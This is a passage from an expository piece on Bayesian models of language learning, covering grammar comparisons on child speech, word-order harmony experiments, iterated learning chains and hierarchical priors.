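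The researchers also made smaller collections containing only the more frequent patterns. The table gives the logarithm of prior times likelihood for the best hand-designed grammar of each type. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Patterns included | Number of patterns | List | One-state | Best regular | Best phrase-structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more occurrences | 8 | −116 | −130 | −138 | −182 |
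| 50 or more | 67 | −1,480 | −764 | −875 | −856 |
| 10 or more | 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | −2,730 |
| All | 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | −27,678 |

Memorising works best for the smallest collection because its eight patterns, which average 1.6 words, can be listed with only eight rules, while the smaller phrase-structure grammar needs 17. With 67 patterns, the list is too long, and the one-state grammar works best because it is so short. It predicts the data poorly, but there aren't yet enough data for this to outweigh its simplicity.

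Phrase structure is the best choice once the sentences are varied enough for its rules to be reused. A context-free grammar can define a noun phrase once and then use it as a subject, as an object or after a preposition. A regular grammar must track what comes next as it produces each word, so it needs separate rules for a noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase and one followed by a relative clause. Covering all 2,336 patterns takes 2,336 rules for the list, 169 for the best regular grammar and 120 for the best context-free grammar.

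### What a gap of 101 means

With all the patterns included, the best phrase-structure grammar scores 101 natural-log units higher than the best regular grammar, which makes it e¹⁰¹, or more than 10⁴³, times as probable. This is equivalent to a description about 146 bits shorter. Its log prior is 516 units higher because it is simpler, but its log likelihood is 415 units lower because it gives some probability to sentences that never occur.

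The ratio of 10⁴³ compares two particular grammars, so it doesn't rule out a better regular grammar that nobody has tried. When Perfors and colleagues used a program to improve their grammars by small changes, the best regular grammar's score rose to −27,311, which is better than the original phrase-structure grammar's score. But the phrase-structure grammar also improved, to −27,000, and the gap widened from 101 to 311. A separate program that built a regular grammar from scratch reached only −28,414. Phrase structure still scored higher, though the searches changed the scores by more than the original gap.

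The learner needed surprisingly little speech to prefer phrase structure. A phrase-structure grammar already scored best on the first recording, an hour of conversation when Adam was two years and three months old. Perfors and colleagues caution that a child could not draw this conclusion so quickly, because their learner is given every word's part of speech and can analyse whole sentences. They also set aside the problem of finding good grammars by designing the starting grammars themselves. Still, the result shows how a learner could discover a general fact about a language before most of its particular rules. There are only a few types of grammar, and every sentence helps to distinguish them, while most sentences are irrelevant to any one rule.

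The phrase-structure grammars also handled complex questions correctly. Adam's data included "eagles that are alive can fly" but not the corresponding question. Both phrase-structure grammars could generate "can eagles that are alive fly?" but not "are eagles that alive can fly?" Simple questions in the data supported a rule that puts an auxiliary before a noun phrase and a verb, and other sentences supported a rule that lets a noun phrase contain a relative clause. The regular grammars could not generate the correct question. Two of them would have needed a rule allowing a verb directly after an adjective, as in "alive fly", and no sentence in the data had that sequence.

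Phrase structure also helped with other new sentences. When the grammars were based on the 67 patterns that occurred at least 50 times, the smaller phrase-structure grammar could analyse 53 per cent of all 2,336 patterns, while the best regular grammar could analyse 32 per cent. But none of these grammars modelled English accurately. The best phrase-structure grammar accepted 84 of the 191 ungrammatical patterns that the researchers had removed.

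### Counting every sentence reverses the result

When Perfors and colleagues counted all 21,671 sentences instead of each pattern once, the best regular grammar scored much higher (−135,704) than the best phrase-structure grammar (−145,729). Counting repetitions gives the learner almost ten times as much data but no new patterns. The grammars' priors stay the same, so fitting the common sentences closely becomes much more important than having a short grammar. This puts phrase-structure grammars at a disadvantage because they set aside more probability for sentences that haven't occurred.

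Perfors and colleagues argue that not every repetition should count as evidence about grammar. People probably don't construct "how's it going?" from scratch every time they say it. The researchers therefore used a version of the adaptor grammar, in which a speaker either builds a new sentence or repeats a stored one. If a pattern occurs six times, the speaker might have built it once, all six times, or any number of times in between. The learner has to work out which is most probable.

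Under this model, the best phrase-structure grammar scored −133,659 and the best regular grammar −133,958. Changes that treated more sentences as repetitions were more likely to improve the score. Treating sentences as repetitions is reasonable, since people do reuse familiar sentences. But there are far too many ways of dividing 21,671 sentences into new and repeated ones, so the researchers could search only some of them. The result also means that the learner needs some way of discounting repetition as well as a preference for short grammars. Perfors and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether that way of discounting repetition would be specific to language. They suggest testing whether people who learn an artificial grammar pay more attention to the variety of sentences than to how often each one occurs.

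### Do phrases explain why rules depend on them?

Berwick and colleagues accept that regular grammars are inadequate for English, but they deny that this addresses Chomsky's argument. A child could know that sentences contain phrases without knowing that rules must refer to them. For example, the child could analyse "the boy who is smiling" as a noun phrase and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. The grammars that Perfors and colleagues compared have no rules relating statements to questions, so their learner never had to choose between a rule based on phrases and one based on word order.

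Berwick and colleagues think the main puzzle is why sentences have some meanings and not others. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It can't mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that is a sensible question. Similarly, "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" sounds odd because listeners connect "was" with "kept". They can't connect it with "lost", even though a lost hiker who kept walking in circles would make more sense. A model that only separates good strings of words from bad ones doesn't explain these limits on meaning.

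Berwick and colleagues base their own explanation on an operation called "merge", which combines two words or phrases into an unordered set. Words acquire an order only when someone pronounces the sentence, so a rule of grammar can't refer to the "first" auxiliary. In Bayesian terms, this is a hard constraint against rules based on word order. Merge alone doesn't explain everything about these questions, so they also need to assume that the auxiliary at the front comes from the structurally closest position, and that nothing can move out of a relative clause inside a subject. They leave open whether these principles are specific to language or follow from something more general, such as efficient computation.

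Perfors and colleagues had seen an earlier version of this objection. They reply that the origin of phrase structure is the more basic question, and that any reasonable way of learning rules about phrases should produce rules that depend on them. Berwick and colleagues call this inference a fallacy, because a rule that moves the first auxiliary can still apply to a sentence that has phrases. Perfors and colleagues also doubt that people form questions by moving words. If a grammar builds questions directly, as theirs does, no auxiliary moves, so there is no need to choose between the two movement rules. The auxiliary at the front of "can eagles that fly eat?" would belong to the main clause from the start. This structure might also explain the sentence's meaning, but their model doesn't represent meanings, so it doesn't show that a child would learn the right one.

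Berwick and colleagues suggest a more direct test. Researchers could add rules relating statements to questions to both regular and context-free grammars, in one version based on phrases and another based on word order. A Bayesian learner could then compare all four combinations. Such rules make a grammar shorter, which raises its prior probability, but they may generate many sentences that nobody says, which lowers its likelihood. Berwick and colleagues regard the outcome as open.

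Research on a related restriction suggests that children could learn some of this from phrases. English speakers don't say "what do you think the joke about was hilarious?", in which "what" belongs after "about", inside the subject. Linguists call phrases that block questions like this "islands". Pearl describes a model she developed with Jon Sprouse that records the phrases between a question word and the place where it belongs, breaks this path into short pieces, and learns how common each piece is. From these counts, the model learned to avoid four kinds of island without the specific constraint that linguists had earlier proposed as innate. It still relied on the assumption that the phrases along the path were the right thing to count.

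### What does "one" stand for?

The English word "one" was a harder problem for Bayesian modellers, because applying the size principle straightforwardly gave the wrong answer. After hearing "here's a yellow bottle, and here's another one", English speakers usually take "one" to mean "yellow bottle". Many linguists conclude that "one" replaces a phrase and not just a noun, because people say "the student with long hair and the one with short hair" but tend to reject "the student of chemistry and the one of physics". On this analysis, "student" needs "of chemistry" to complete its phrase, so "one" can't replace "student" alone. "Bottle" can be either a noun or a whole phrase, so a sentence about a bottle and "another one" doesn't show which of the two "one" replaces.

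In 2003 Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues showed 18-month-olds a yellow bottle while a voice said "look, a yellow bottle". The infants then saw a yellow bottle and a blue bottle. Those who heard "do you see another one?" looked longer at the yellow bottle, while those who heard a neutral question looked longer at the blue one. Lidz and colleagues also found that parents hardly ever provide decisive evidence, such as saying that there isn't another one when a blue bottle is in view. They concluded that infants must already know that "one" stands for a phrase.

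Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl replied in 2004 that infants could learn this from the absence of certain examples. Suppose that one bottle in five is yellow. If "one" just meant "bottle", then "another one" after "a yellow bottle" should refer to a bottle of some other colour four times out of five. Each time it refers to a yellow bottle, the odds that "one" means "yellow bottle" rather than "bottle" rise by a factor of five, so three examples would raise them by a factor of 125. This inference uses the size principle again and requires no innate knowledge about "one" in particular.

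In 2009 Lisa Pearl and Lidz showed that this solution depends on which sentences the learner uses. Parents much more often say things like "look, a bottle! There's another one", with no adjective. Here "one" could stand for either a noun or a phrase, but phrases also include "yellow bottle" and "big bottle", so nouns are the smaller category. The size principle therefore favours the wrong answer. If only a quarter of the relevant phrases consisted of a single noun, each such sentence would favour "noun" over "phrase" by four to one. A learner that used all the data chose the wrong category, while one that ignored the sentences without an adjective succeeded. Pearl and Lidz argued that such a restriction on the learner's data must be specific to language.

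Pearl and Benjamin Mis later found that a learner could do as well by using more data as by ignoring some. When a parent says "look, a yellow bottle! Do you want it?", "it" refers to the yellow bottle. A learner that treats "one" and "it" as similar words gets a lot of evidence that such words refer to things with the property just mentioned. This learner reproduced the infants' preference for the yellow bottle without ignoring any sentences, but it needed a bias toward learning about "one" from other pronouns. It also didn't acquire the adult rule, because it still treated "one" as standing for a noun when nobody had mentioned a property. The infants in the 2003 experiment might not have acquired that rule either, in which case their preference for the yellow bottle doesn't show that they had the knowledge Lidz and colleagues thought must be innate.

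## How can the priors that people hold be measured?

A child's prior is hard to measure from how she learns her native language, because nobody knows exactly which sentences she has heard. In artificial language learning, researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a small language and choosing every example themselves. If people who learn it keep departing from the examples in the same direction, their prior probably favours that direction. In iterated learning, each person in a chain learns from what the previous person produced, so a bias too slight to notice in one learner can build up along the chain.

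### An invented language with mixed word orders

English speakers put adjectives and numerals before the noun, as in "red birds" and "three birds", while Yoruba speakers put both after it. Hebrew speakers put numerals before the noun and adjectives after it. Sinhala speakers do the opposite, which is like saying "red birds" but "birds three". The linguist Joseph Greenberg's 1963 sample of 30 languages included none of the Sinhala type. A larger survey, whose counts appear in Culbertson's *New approaches to Greenbergian word order dependencies* (2017), includes some, but this type is the rarest of the four.

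| Number of languages | Adjective before noun | Adjective after noun |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral before noun | 251 (English) | 168 (Hebrew) |
| Numeral after noun | 37 (Sinhala) | 509 (Yoruba) |

These counts suggest that learners may prefer "harmonic" orders, in which adjectives and numerals go on the same side of the noun. Learners may also particularly dislike the Sinhala combination.

Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre (2012), in *Learning biases predict a word order universal*, tested both ideas on English-speaking undergraduates. An alien in a computer game taught them names for ten unfamiliar objects, along with five adjectives and five numerals. They then saw pictures and heard two-word phrases that paired a noun with an adjective or a numeral. For each participant, one of the four combinations in the table was the main pattern, and 70 per cent of the phrases followed it. The other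 30 per cent, chosen at random, had the opposite order. Afterwards, the participants described pictures themselves.

All four combinations are easy to learn from consistent examples, so the researchers used a mixture to reveal differences between them. Learners often regularise a random mixture, using the more common form more often than they heard it. In a 2009 experiment by Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport, adults learned a language in which one word, similar to "the", went with 60 per cent of nouns. The adults roughly reproduced the mixture when the remaining nouns had no such word, but when sixteen other words shared the remaining 40 per cent, they used the main word much more often than they had heard it. Children also regularised simpler mixtures that adults reproduced.

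In the word-order experiment, both harmonic groups regularised strongly. The group with the English pattern put numerals before the noun about 85 per cent of the time. The group with the Hebrew pattern regularised less. Nobody in the group with the Sinhala pattern regularised it, and this group put numerals after the noun less often than the alien had.

Participants earned points for matching the order the alien would use, which encourages regularising. Always choosing the more common order is right 70 per cent of the time, while reproducing the 70/30 mixture is right only 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3²). But the incentive was the same in all four groups, so it can't explain the differences between them. Culbertson and Smolensky (2012), in *A Bayesian Model of Biases in Artificial Language Learning*, also repeated the experiment without this feedback and got the same result.

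### Turning the results into a prior

The simplest way to get from behaviour to a prior, according to Griffiths (2009), is to build several models with different priors and see which one behaves most like people. Culbertson, Smolensky and Wilson (2013), in *Cognitive Biases, Linguistic Universals, and Constraint-Based Grammar Learning*, did this for the word-order experiment. Each of their grammars gives a strength of zero or more to four rules: put modifiers first, put modifiers last, put numerals first, and put numerals last. The first two rules apply to adjectives and numerals alike. If the rules in favour of an order are stronger than those against it by u, speakers use that order with probability

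1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Using an order 70 per cent of the time requires u = 0.85. A harmonic language needs only one rule for this, since "put modifiers first" with a strength of 0.85 covers both adjectives and numerals. In a language of the Sinhala type, that rule also pushes numerals to the front, so "put numerals last" needs a strength of 1.7 to cancel it and leave 0.85.

The prior penalises the rules "put numerals first" and "put numerals last". At strength w, the first multiplies a grammar's prior probability by e^(−0.41w²) and the second by e^(−1.45w²). With w = 1.7, the penalty makes a grammar of the Hebrew type about 3 times less probable and one of the Sinhala type about 66 times less probable. The constraint is soft because these penalties are finite. If the second were infinite, nobody could learn a language like Sinhala. Another part of the prior favours grammars that use one order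 almost all the time, which accounts for regularisation.

The researchers chose the sizes of the two penalties and of the preference for regularity to fit the participants' behaviour. The model matched each group's average and fitted a repetition of the experiment equally well. However, it predicted the same behaviour for adjectives and numerals, while the groups actually differed mainly in the numerals. A version with six adjustable parameters captured this pattern, but the researchers preferred the simpler model, partly because the more complex one made it harder for a learner to find the best grammar.

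Both versions make the same grammars less probable, but by different amounts. In the six-number version, the penalty on "put numerals first" is e^(−1.12w²), with an exponent nearly three times larger than in the other version. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the direction of the bias, but the estimate of its size depends on the model's other assumptions.

### Could the bias come from the learners' own language?

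A general preference for simplicity would explain why people favour harmonic orders, since "the noun comes last" is one rule and the Hebrew and Sinhala patterns each need two. But it would not explain why the Sinhala pattern was harder than the Hebrew one. Goldberg (2013), in *Substantive learning bias or an effect of familiarity?*, points out that the evidence for this second difference was weaker. The overall difference between the two groups was only marginally significant, although the difference for numerals was clear.

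Goldberg also suggests that the participants were relying on languages they already knew. English speakers often put adjectives after nouns or pronouns, as in "something blue". Goldberg estimates that in a collection of 450 million words, "something" came before an adjective describing it about 25,000 times, but never before a numeral counting it. The Hebrew pattern would therefore seem more familiar to English speakers than the Sinhala one. Some participants may also have known Hebrew or Spanish, which has the same pattern. The original researchers asked about this, but only 23 people replied.

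English might even explain the preference for harmony, because English speakers are used to putting adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. *A learning bias for word order harmony* (Culbertson, Franck and colleagues, 2020) tested this by teaching a smaller language to 47 French-speaking and 43 Hebrew-speaking children, most of them six or seven years old. In both native languages, numerals come before the noun and most kinds of adjective come after it. If the children had just transferred this habit, they should have preferred the same mixed pattern in the new language. But 71 of the 90 children mostly used a harmonic order, whichever pattern they had been taught. Another 16 mostly used a mixed order, which for 15 of them was the order of their native language.

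This is strong evidence that familiarity with English isn't the source of the preference for harmony. The Hebrew-speaking children provide the clearer test, because French children mostly hear adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. Common French adjectives like "petit" come before the noun, as numerals do, and in recordings of French mothers talking to small children, 93 per cent of the adjectives came before it. Another possible explanation for the preference is that some children treated the six new modifiers alike because they hadn't sorted them into adjectives and numerals.

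The experiment provides much less evidence about the Sinhala pattern. Only one child preferred it, but the children might have avoided it out of habit, because it is the exact opposite of their native pattern. A better test would use native speakers of a language like Sinhala.

### From adults to infants

An adult's prior for a new language includes everything the adult has already learned. The same study tested university students in Geneva and Jerusalem whose first language was French or Hebrew. Of the 159 who had a classifiable preference or tied between orders, 120 mostly used a harmonic order. But 82 of those 120 chose the English order, and almost all the students spoke English. Students who spoke English better were no more likely to choose its order, though some knowledge of English might be enough to make people favor it. The students' choices are therefore weaker evidence of what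 people prefer before they know any language.

Children have had less experience with language than adults, yet their preference for harmonic orders seems to be stronger. In *Harmonic biases in child learners*, Culbertson and Newport (2015) gave English-speaking six- and seven-year-olds a simplified version of the task. Almost all of them produced harmonic orders, including many who had heard mostly mixed ones. In a later experiment by the same researchers, children produced harmonic orders even when every example followed a mixed pattern. A preference that comes from years of using a language should be weaker in children than in adults, so these results make experience a less likely explanation. They don't rule it out, because six-year-olds have already mastered the basic word order of their language.

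Culbertson and Schuler (2019) review experiments that taught invented languages to infants, but infants can't do this task because they can't describe pictures. Toddlers' speech gives some idea of how strong the preference could be. Culbertson, Franck and colleagues examined recordings of five French children between the ages of one and three. The children made no word-order errors in 258 uses of numerals with nouns, and six in 704 uses of adjectives with nouns. If these children had a preference for harmony, ordinary French had already overcome it. A bias can therefore be strong enough to dominate the results of a half-hour experiment and still make little difference to a child who hears thousands of examples.

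### Why a chain of learners can reveal the prior

Suppose one person learns a language from some examples and then produces examples for a second person, who does the same for a third, and so on. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) assumed that all the learners have the same prior, follow Bayes' rule and "sample" from the posterior, so that a learner has a 70 per cent chance of adopting a language whose posterior probability is 0.7. They proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that the last learner speaks a given language approaches the prior probability of that language, whatever the first learner heard.

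Take two languages, A and B, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner hears one sentence, which points to the speaker's language 80 per cent of the time and to the other language 20 per cent of the time. After a sentence that points to A, the posterior of A is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.857.

After a sentence that points to B, it is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.273.

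A learner whose teacher speaks A will therefore adopt A with probability 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 ≈ 0.740. If the teacher speaks B, the probability of adopting A is 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 ≈ 0.390. When the teacher speaks A with probability x, the learner adopts it with probability

0.740x + 0.390(1 − x).

This equals x only when x is 0.6. If the first teacher speaks B, the probabilities that successive learners speak A are 0.39, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59. If the first teacher speaks A, they are 0.74, 0.65 and 0.62. Individual chains continue to switch between the languages, but after enough generations the current learner will speak A in about 60 per cent of them.

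The general proof takes only a few steps. Suppose that the probability of a teacher speaking each language h equals its prior, P(h). The probability that the learner hears the data d is then the sum of P(d | h) × P(h) over all the languages, which is P(d), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The probability that the learner adopts h is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h),

where the sums are over all possible data. The last step works because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to one. Once the probabilities match the prior, they therefore stay there. A standard theorem about chains of this kind shows that they also get there from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually move from any language to any other and don't alternate in a fixed cycle.

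The amount of data affects only how fast the process runs. If the sentence pointed to the right language just 55 per cent of the time, the first learner would already speak A with a probability of about 0.6. More reliable data slow the process down, because each learner is more likely to end up with the teacher's language.

### Learners who always choose the most probable language

The outcome changes if learners always adopt the language with the highest posterior. In the example with 80 per cent reliability, the posterior of A is 0.857 after one kind of sentence and 0.273 after the other, so the learner always adopts the language that the sentence favours. Both languages are equally likely to be passed on to the next generation, so the probability of A settles at 0.5.

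If the sentence is right only 55 per cent of the time, the posterior of A after a sentence that points to B is

(0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) ≈ 0.55.

The learner adopts A even then, so every learner in the chain speaks A and the probability of A is 1.0. The table gives the long-run probability of A for several priors.

| Prior of A | Learners sample | Learners choose the most probable, data 80% reliable | Learners choose the most probable, data 55% reliable |
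|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, pointed out that when learners favour the most probable language, a chain can turn a weak bias into a universal pattern, so a slight preference can lead to the same result as a strong one. A chain that always ends with A would then show that learners prefer A, but not by how much.

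It isn't clear whether people are more like learners who sample or learners who choose the most probable option. Griffiths and Kalish cite many experiments in which people's choices match the probabilities, as sampling predicts. Regularisation looks more like choosing the most probable option, although a sampling learner whose prior favours regular languages would also regularise.

The theorem also assumes that each learner has a single teacher. Suppose instead that everyone in a large community hears one sentence from each of ten people but treats the sentences as coming from one speaker, with the same priors and 80 per cent reliability as in the first example. The community's starting language then matters more than the prior. A community that starts with A will remain about 97 per cent A, and one that starts with B will remain about 95 per cent B, even though the prior favours A and learners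 sample from their posteriors.

### Chains of people

Psychologists have run iterated learning experiments with people. In one experiment, participants learned how one quantity depended on another, and each participant's answers became the examples for the next. Chains of participants that began with different relationships mostly ended with a straight line in which both quantities rose together. People also find this relationship the easiest to learn, so the result matches an independent measure of their bias.

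In another experiment, each new object had two names. A single learner roughly reproduced the frequency of each name, and so seemed to have no bias towards regularity. But over a chain of learners, one name usually displaced the other.

Chains can also produce grammatical structure. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews evidence that languages become compositional when people pass them on, meaning that parts of a word or sentence come to stand for parts of its meaning. This happens because learners hear only some of the language and have to work out the rest. In a 2008 experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith, the first participant in each chain learned random names for moving coloured shapes. Participants saw names for only about half of the 27 combinations of shape, colour and movement, then had to name them all.

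In the first version, one name spread to many different pictures, which made the languages easier to learn but less useful. In a second version, the researchers removed such duplicates before passing the names on, and the languages developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement. The participants in both versions came from the same population and presumably had similar priors, so the final languages depended on the need to tell meanings apart as well as on what people found easy to learn.

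### Can a prior be read off the world's languages?

Every human language has passed through many generations of learners. The world's languages could therefore be treated as the result of a huge iterated learning experiment if they were independent chains that had run for long enough, with learners who sample and speakers who choose their words without regard to how useful they are. The share of languages with a given pattern would then estimate that pattern's prior. The Sinhala pattern accounts for 4 per cent of the languages in the survey, so its prior would be 0.04.

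Languages are not independent, because many inherited their word order from a common ancestor or borrowed it from neighbours. Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger give the example of the Balkans, where Greek, Albanian, Bulgarian and other languages from separate branches share features after long contact. Languages with the Sinhala pattern are found in three small areas, as Culbertson points out, and many of those with the Yoruba pattern are in Africa. The 37 languages with the Sinhala pattern may therefore represent only a few independent developments.

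Many chains may also be too short to reveal the prior. Suppose that the speech a child hears points to the right one of two languages 99.9 per cent of the time, and that the priors are again 0.6 and 0.4. A chain of sampling learners would then take about 166 generations, or more than 4,000 years, to get halfway to the prior. Languages that separated a few thousand years ago could still resemble each other mainly because they share an ancestor.

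Even independent languages can share a pattern for historical reasons. In another set of counts reported by Culbertson, Franck and colleagues, 926 of 981 languages put verbs and adpositions (words like "down" in "down the road") on the same side of their nouns. This is weaker evidence of a preference for harmony than it appears, because the orders could match even if learners had no such preference. New adpositions often develop from verbs, and a word that has always come before its noun will probably stay there when its function changes.

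Patterns can also spread because they help people communicate. Scientific American's *How to Understand the Deep Structures of Language* illustrates this with a sentence in which every word appears twice. No language repeats every word like this, most likely because it would waste effort. Likewise, a very simple language may be missing because it would be of little use, even if its prior is high.

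For these reasons, Culbertson recommends using the world's languages to form hypotheses about learners' biases, then testing those hypotheses in experiments. Experiments have provided good evidence for the preference for harmony, but the evidence for a separate bias against the Sinhala pattern is weaker.

A pattern found in every language would not prove that learners have a strong constraint. If each learner in a chain always chooses the most probable language, a pattern with a prior probability of 0.56 can become universal. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths conclude that strong universals don't require strong innate biases, and that natural selection might have little effect on a bias's strength if weak and strong biases lead to the same languages.

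## Where does a learner's prior come from?

A bias that people show when learning an invented language, such as a preference for harmonic word orders, could have at least three sources. People might have learned it from earlier experience. Natural selection might have made it innate because it helped children learn to talk. Or it might follow from limits on memory, processing and communication that affect much more than language. A bias can have more than one of these sources, and the same prior can describe its effects whichever sources it has.

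### Bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that each holds only black marbles or only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally reveal little about the rest, but the earlier bags suggest that every bag has just one colour, so the others in this bag are probably black too. Goodman called a general expectation of this kind an overhypothesis.

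Suppose a learner gives equal prior probability to two overhypotheses. Under the first, every bag is uniform, and half the bags are black. Under the second, every bag is an even mixture. The learner draws two marbles from each of several large bags. The two always match if bags are uniform and match half the time if they are mixed, so each matching pair doubles the odds in favour of uniform bags. After ten matching pairs, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If the first marble from the next bag is black, the learner expects the second to be black with a probability above 0.999. Without the earlier bags, that probability would have been 0.75.

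The learner's prior for the new bag therefore comes from the old ones. A model that learns about each bag and about bags in general at the same time is called a hierarchical Bayesian model. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, used one that allows for every degree of mixture. It has three levels:

- θ is the proportion of each colour in a particular bag.
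- α and β describe the whole stack. β is the average proportion of each colour, and α measures how mixed the bags are. When α is small, each bag has nearly one colour. When α is large, each bag resembles the stack as a whole.
- λ describes what the learner expects α to be before opening any bags. The researchers fixed this in advance.

After seeing ten bags of black marbles and ten of white, the model predicted from one black marble that 99 per cent of a new bag was black. A version with α and β fixed predicted 75 per cent, whatever the earlier bags contained. When the earlier bags all held a mix of colours, the full model learned that one marble reveals little about a bag.

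Children seem to learn an overhypothesis about the names of objects. By the age of two, they expect things with the same name to have the same shape, even if the colours and textures differ. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks playing with four pairs of objects, each pair with its own invented name. The objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then saw a new object with a new name and had to find another of the same kind. They chose the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a second experiment, although children of that age don't normally show this preference.

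Kemp and colleagues gave their model the same eight objects, and it also learned a preference for shape. Their marble simulations explain why so few objects can be enough. With 64 marbles to draw, the model learned most about bags in general from two marbles in each of 32 bags. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags taught it nothing about how mixed the bags were. However, the model doesn't explain why children who had the same training without hearing the names failed to extend the preference to new kinds of object. It predicts that they should have done so, provided they realised which objects belonged together.

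### How a general principle can come first

It is natural to assume that a learner must know many particular cases before drawing a general conclusion from them. The marbles show why this is wrong. Suppose that every bag is either an even mixture or 80 per cent one colour, with black and white equally likely to be the main colour. Again the learner doesn't know which kind of bag the stack contains, and draws two marbles from each of 100 bags. Pairs match 68 per cent of the time if the bags have a main colour and 50 per cent of the time if they don't. If 68 pairs match, the odds that the bags have a main colour are

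(0.68/0.5)⁶⁸ × (0.32/0.5)³² ≈ 750 to 1.

The learner is now almost certain of the general principle. But 32 of the bags yielded one marble of each colour, so the learner has no idea which colour is the main one in those bags. Each bag provides only weak evidence about the general principle, but there are 100 of them, whereas the learner has seen only two marbles from any particular bag.

Kemp and colleagues suggest that some knowledge may look innate only because children learn it so quickly. A child might become confident about a general property of grammar while understanding few of the sentences that support it, much as the learner that compared whole grammars preferred phrase structure after an hour of speech. Early knowledge is therefore weaker evidence of innate knowledge, but showing that children learned a particular principle early would still require evidence about what they had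 heard by then.

### Which verbs go in which constructions?

*Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) applies the same model to verbs. Each verb is like a bag, and each use of it in a particular construction is like a marble. Some verbs, like "give", allow two constructions and others, like "donate", allow only one, so a child needs to learn which constructions each verb allows and how much verbs vary in general.

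Adults can learn both from an invented language. In a 2008 experiment by Elizabeth Wonnacott and colleagues, people spent five days learning eight verbs and two constructions with the same meaning. One group heard every verb in both constructions, seven times as often in the first as in the second. The other group heard seven verbs only in the first construction and one only in the second. Overall, both groups heard the first construction 87.5 per cent of the time.

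The participants then heard new verbs, each in only one construction. The first group used these verbs in both constructions, in roughly the proportions of the language as a whole. The second group mostly used each new verb in the construction they had heard it in. The two groups had learned different priors for new verbs, and the difference must have come from how the constructions were distributed over the earlier verbs.

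The hierarchical model also behaved differently after the two kinds of training. After learning the first group's language, it was given a new verb in the rarer construction and predicted that the verb would appear in the other construction 60 per cent of the time, while people used that construction nearly 87.5 per cent of the time. The model had a slight built-in bias towards each verb favouring one construction. When Perfors and colleagues added another level so that the model learned this bias too, its prediction rose to nearly 87.5 per cent, so in this case building less into the learner made it more like people.

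They also tested a version that could sort verbs into classes, using what adults said to Adam, the boy whose recordings they had used to study phrase structure. "Give" occurred 106 times in the form without "to" and 44 times with it, "say" six times, always with "to", and "explain" once, also with "to". The model separated verbs that occurred in both forms from those that occurred in only one, without being given the number of classes. Its estimates were less certain for rare verbs, so it was more likely to use them in a form in which they had not appeared. These errors became less common as it received more speech. Children also make more errors with rarer verbs, and fewer as they get older.

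These results help with a problem in learning from what people don't say. Suppose a child has heard "donate" twenty times with "to" and never without it. How strongly this suggests that "donate the museum some money" is ungrammatical depends on how verbs in the language usually behave. If most verbs keep to one construction, a few examples are enough, but if most alternate freely, the child needs many more. A hierarchical learner can infer how verbs usually behave from the other verbs it hears.

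The learner still needs to know which absences matter. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that there are infinitely many unheard sentences, and deciding which of them are ungrammatical is almost the original problem. Perfors and colleagues reply that they have solved part of it, since their model can rule out a construction once they specify which alternatives it should compare. They acknowledge that they gave the model the two competing constructions and don't explain how a child would find them.

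### Could natural selection have supplied the prior?

Learning can't explain expectations that children have before any relevant experience. Evolution might explain them through the Baldwin effect. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020) describe this as a process in which something that individuals once had to learn acquires a genetic basis. Suppose everyone in a community puts verbs before objects. Children born expecting this order would learn the language sooner. If learning sooner helped them survive and reproduce, the genes behind the expectation would spread.

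Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009) argue in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* that languages change too fast for natural selection to build their structure into learners' genes. In their simulations, a gene could bias learners towards one form of a grammatical feature, towards the other, or towards neither. When the language stayed the same, learners with the right bias had more offspring, and the language's structure gradually became encoded in their genes. When the language kept changing, a bias that had helped one generation hindered a later one, and genes that gave no bias did better. In Old English, for example, objects often came before verbs, but by about 1500 they nearly always came after. That change took about twenty generations, which is a very short time for natural selection to replace one preference with another.

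The researchers also let genes influence how the language changed, which might have kept the language stable enough for other genes to adapt to it. According to *Language driven by culture, not biology* (2009), University College London's account of the work, genes and language then evolved together only if genes already determined almost all of the language.

*The language faculty that wasn't* makes a similar argument by comparing language with vision. The visual world has been fairly stable for tens of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to build specialised machinery for seeing. Language is usually thought to be only 100,000 to 200,000 years old. Populations also show little sign of having adapted to their own languages. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (2012) points out that the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and modern Europeans separated at least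 40,000 years ago, yet Aboriginal Australians readily learn English.

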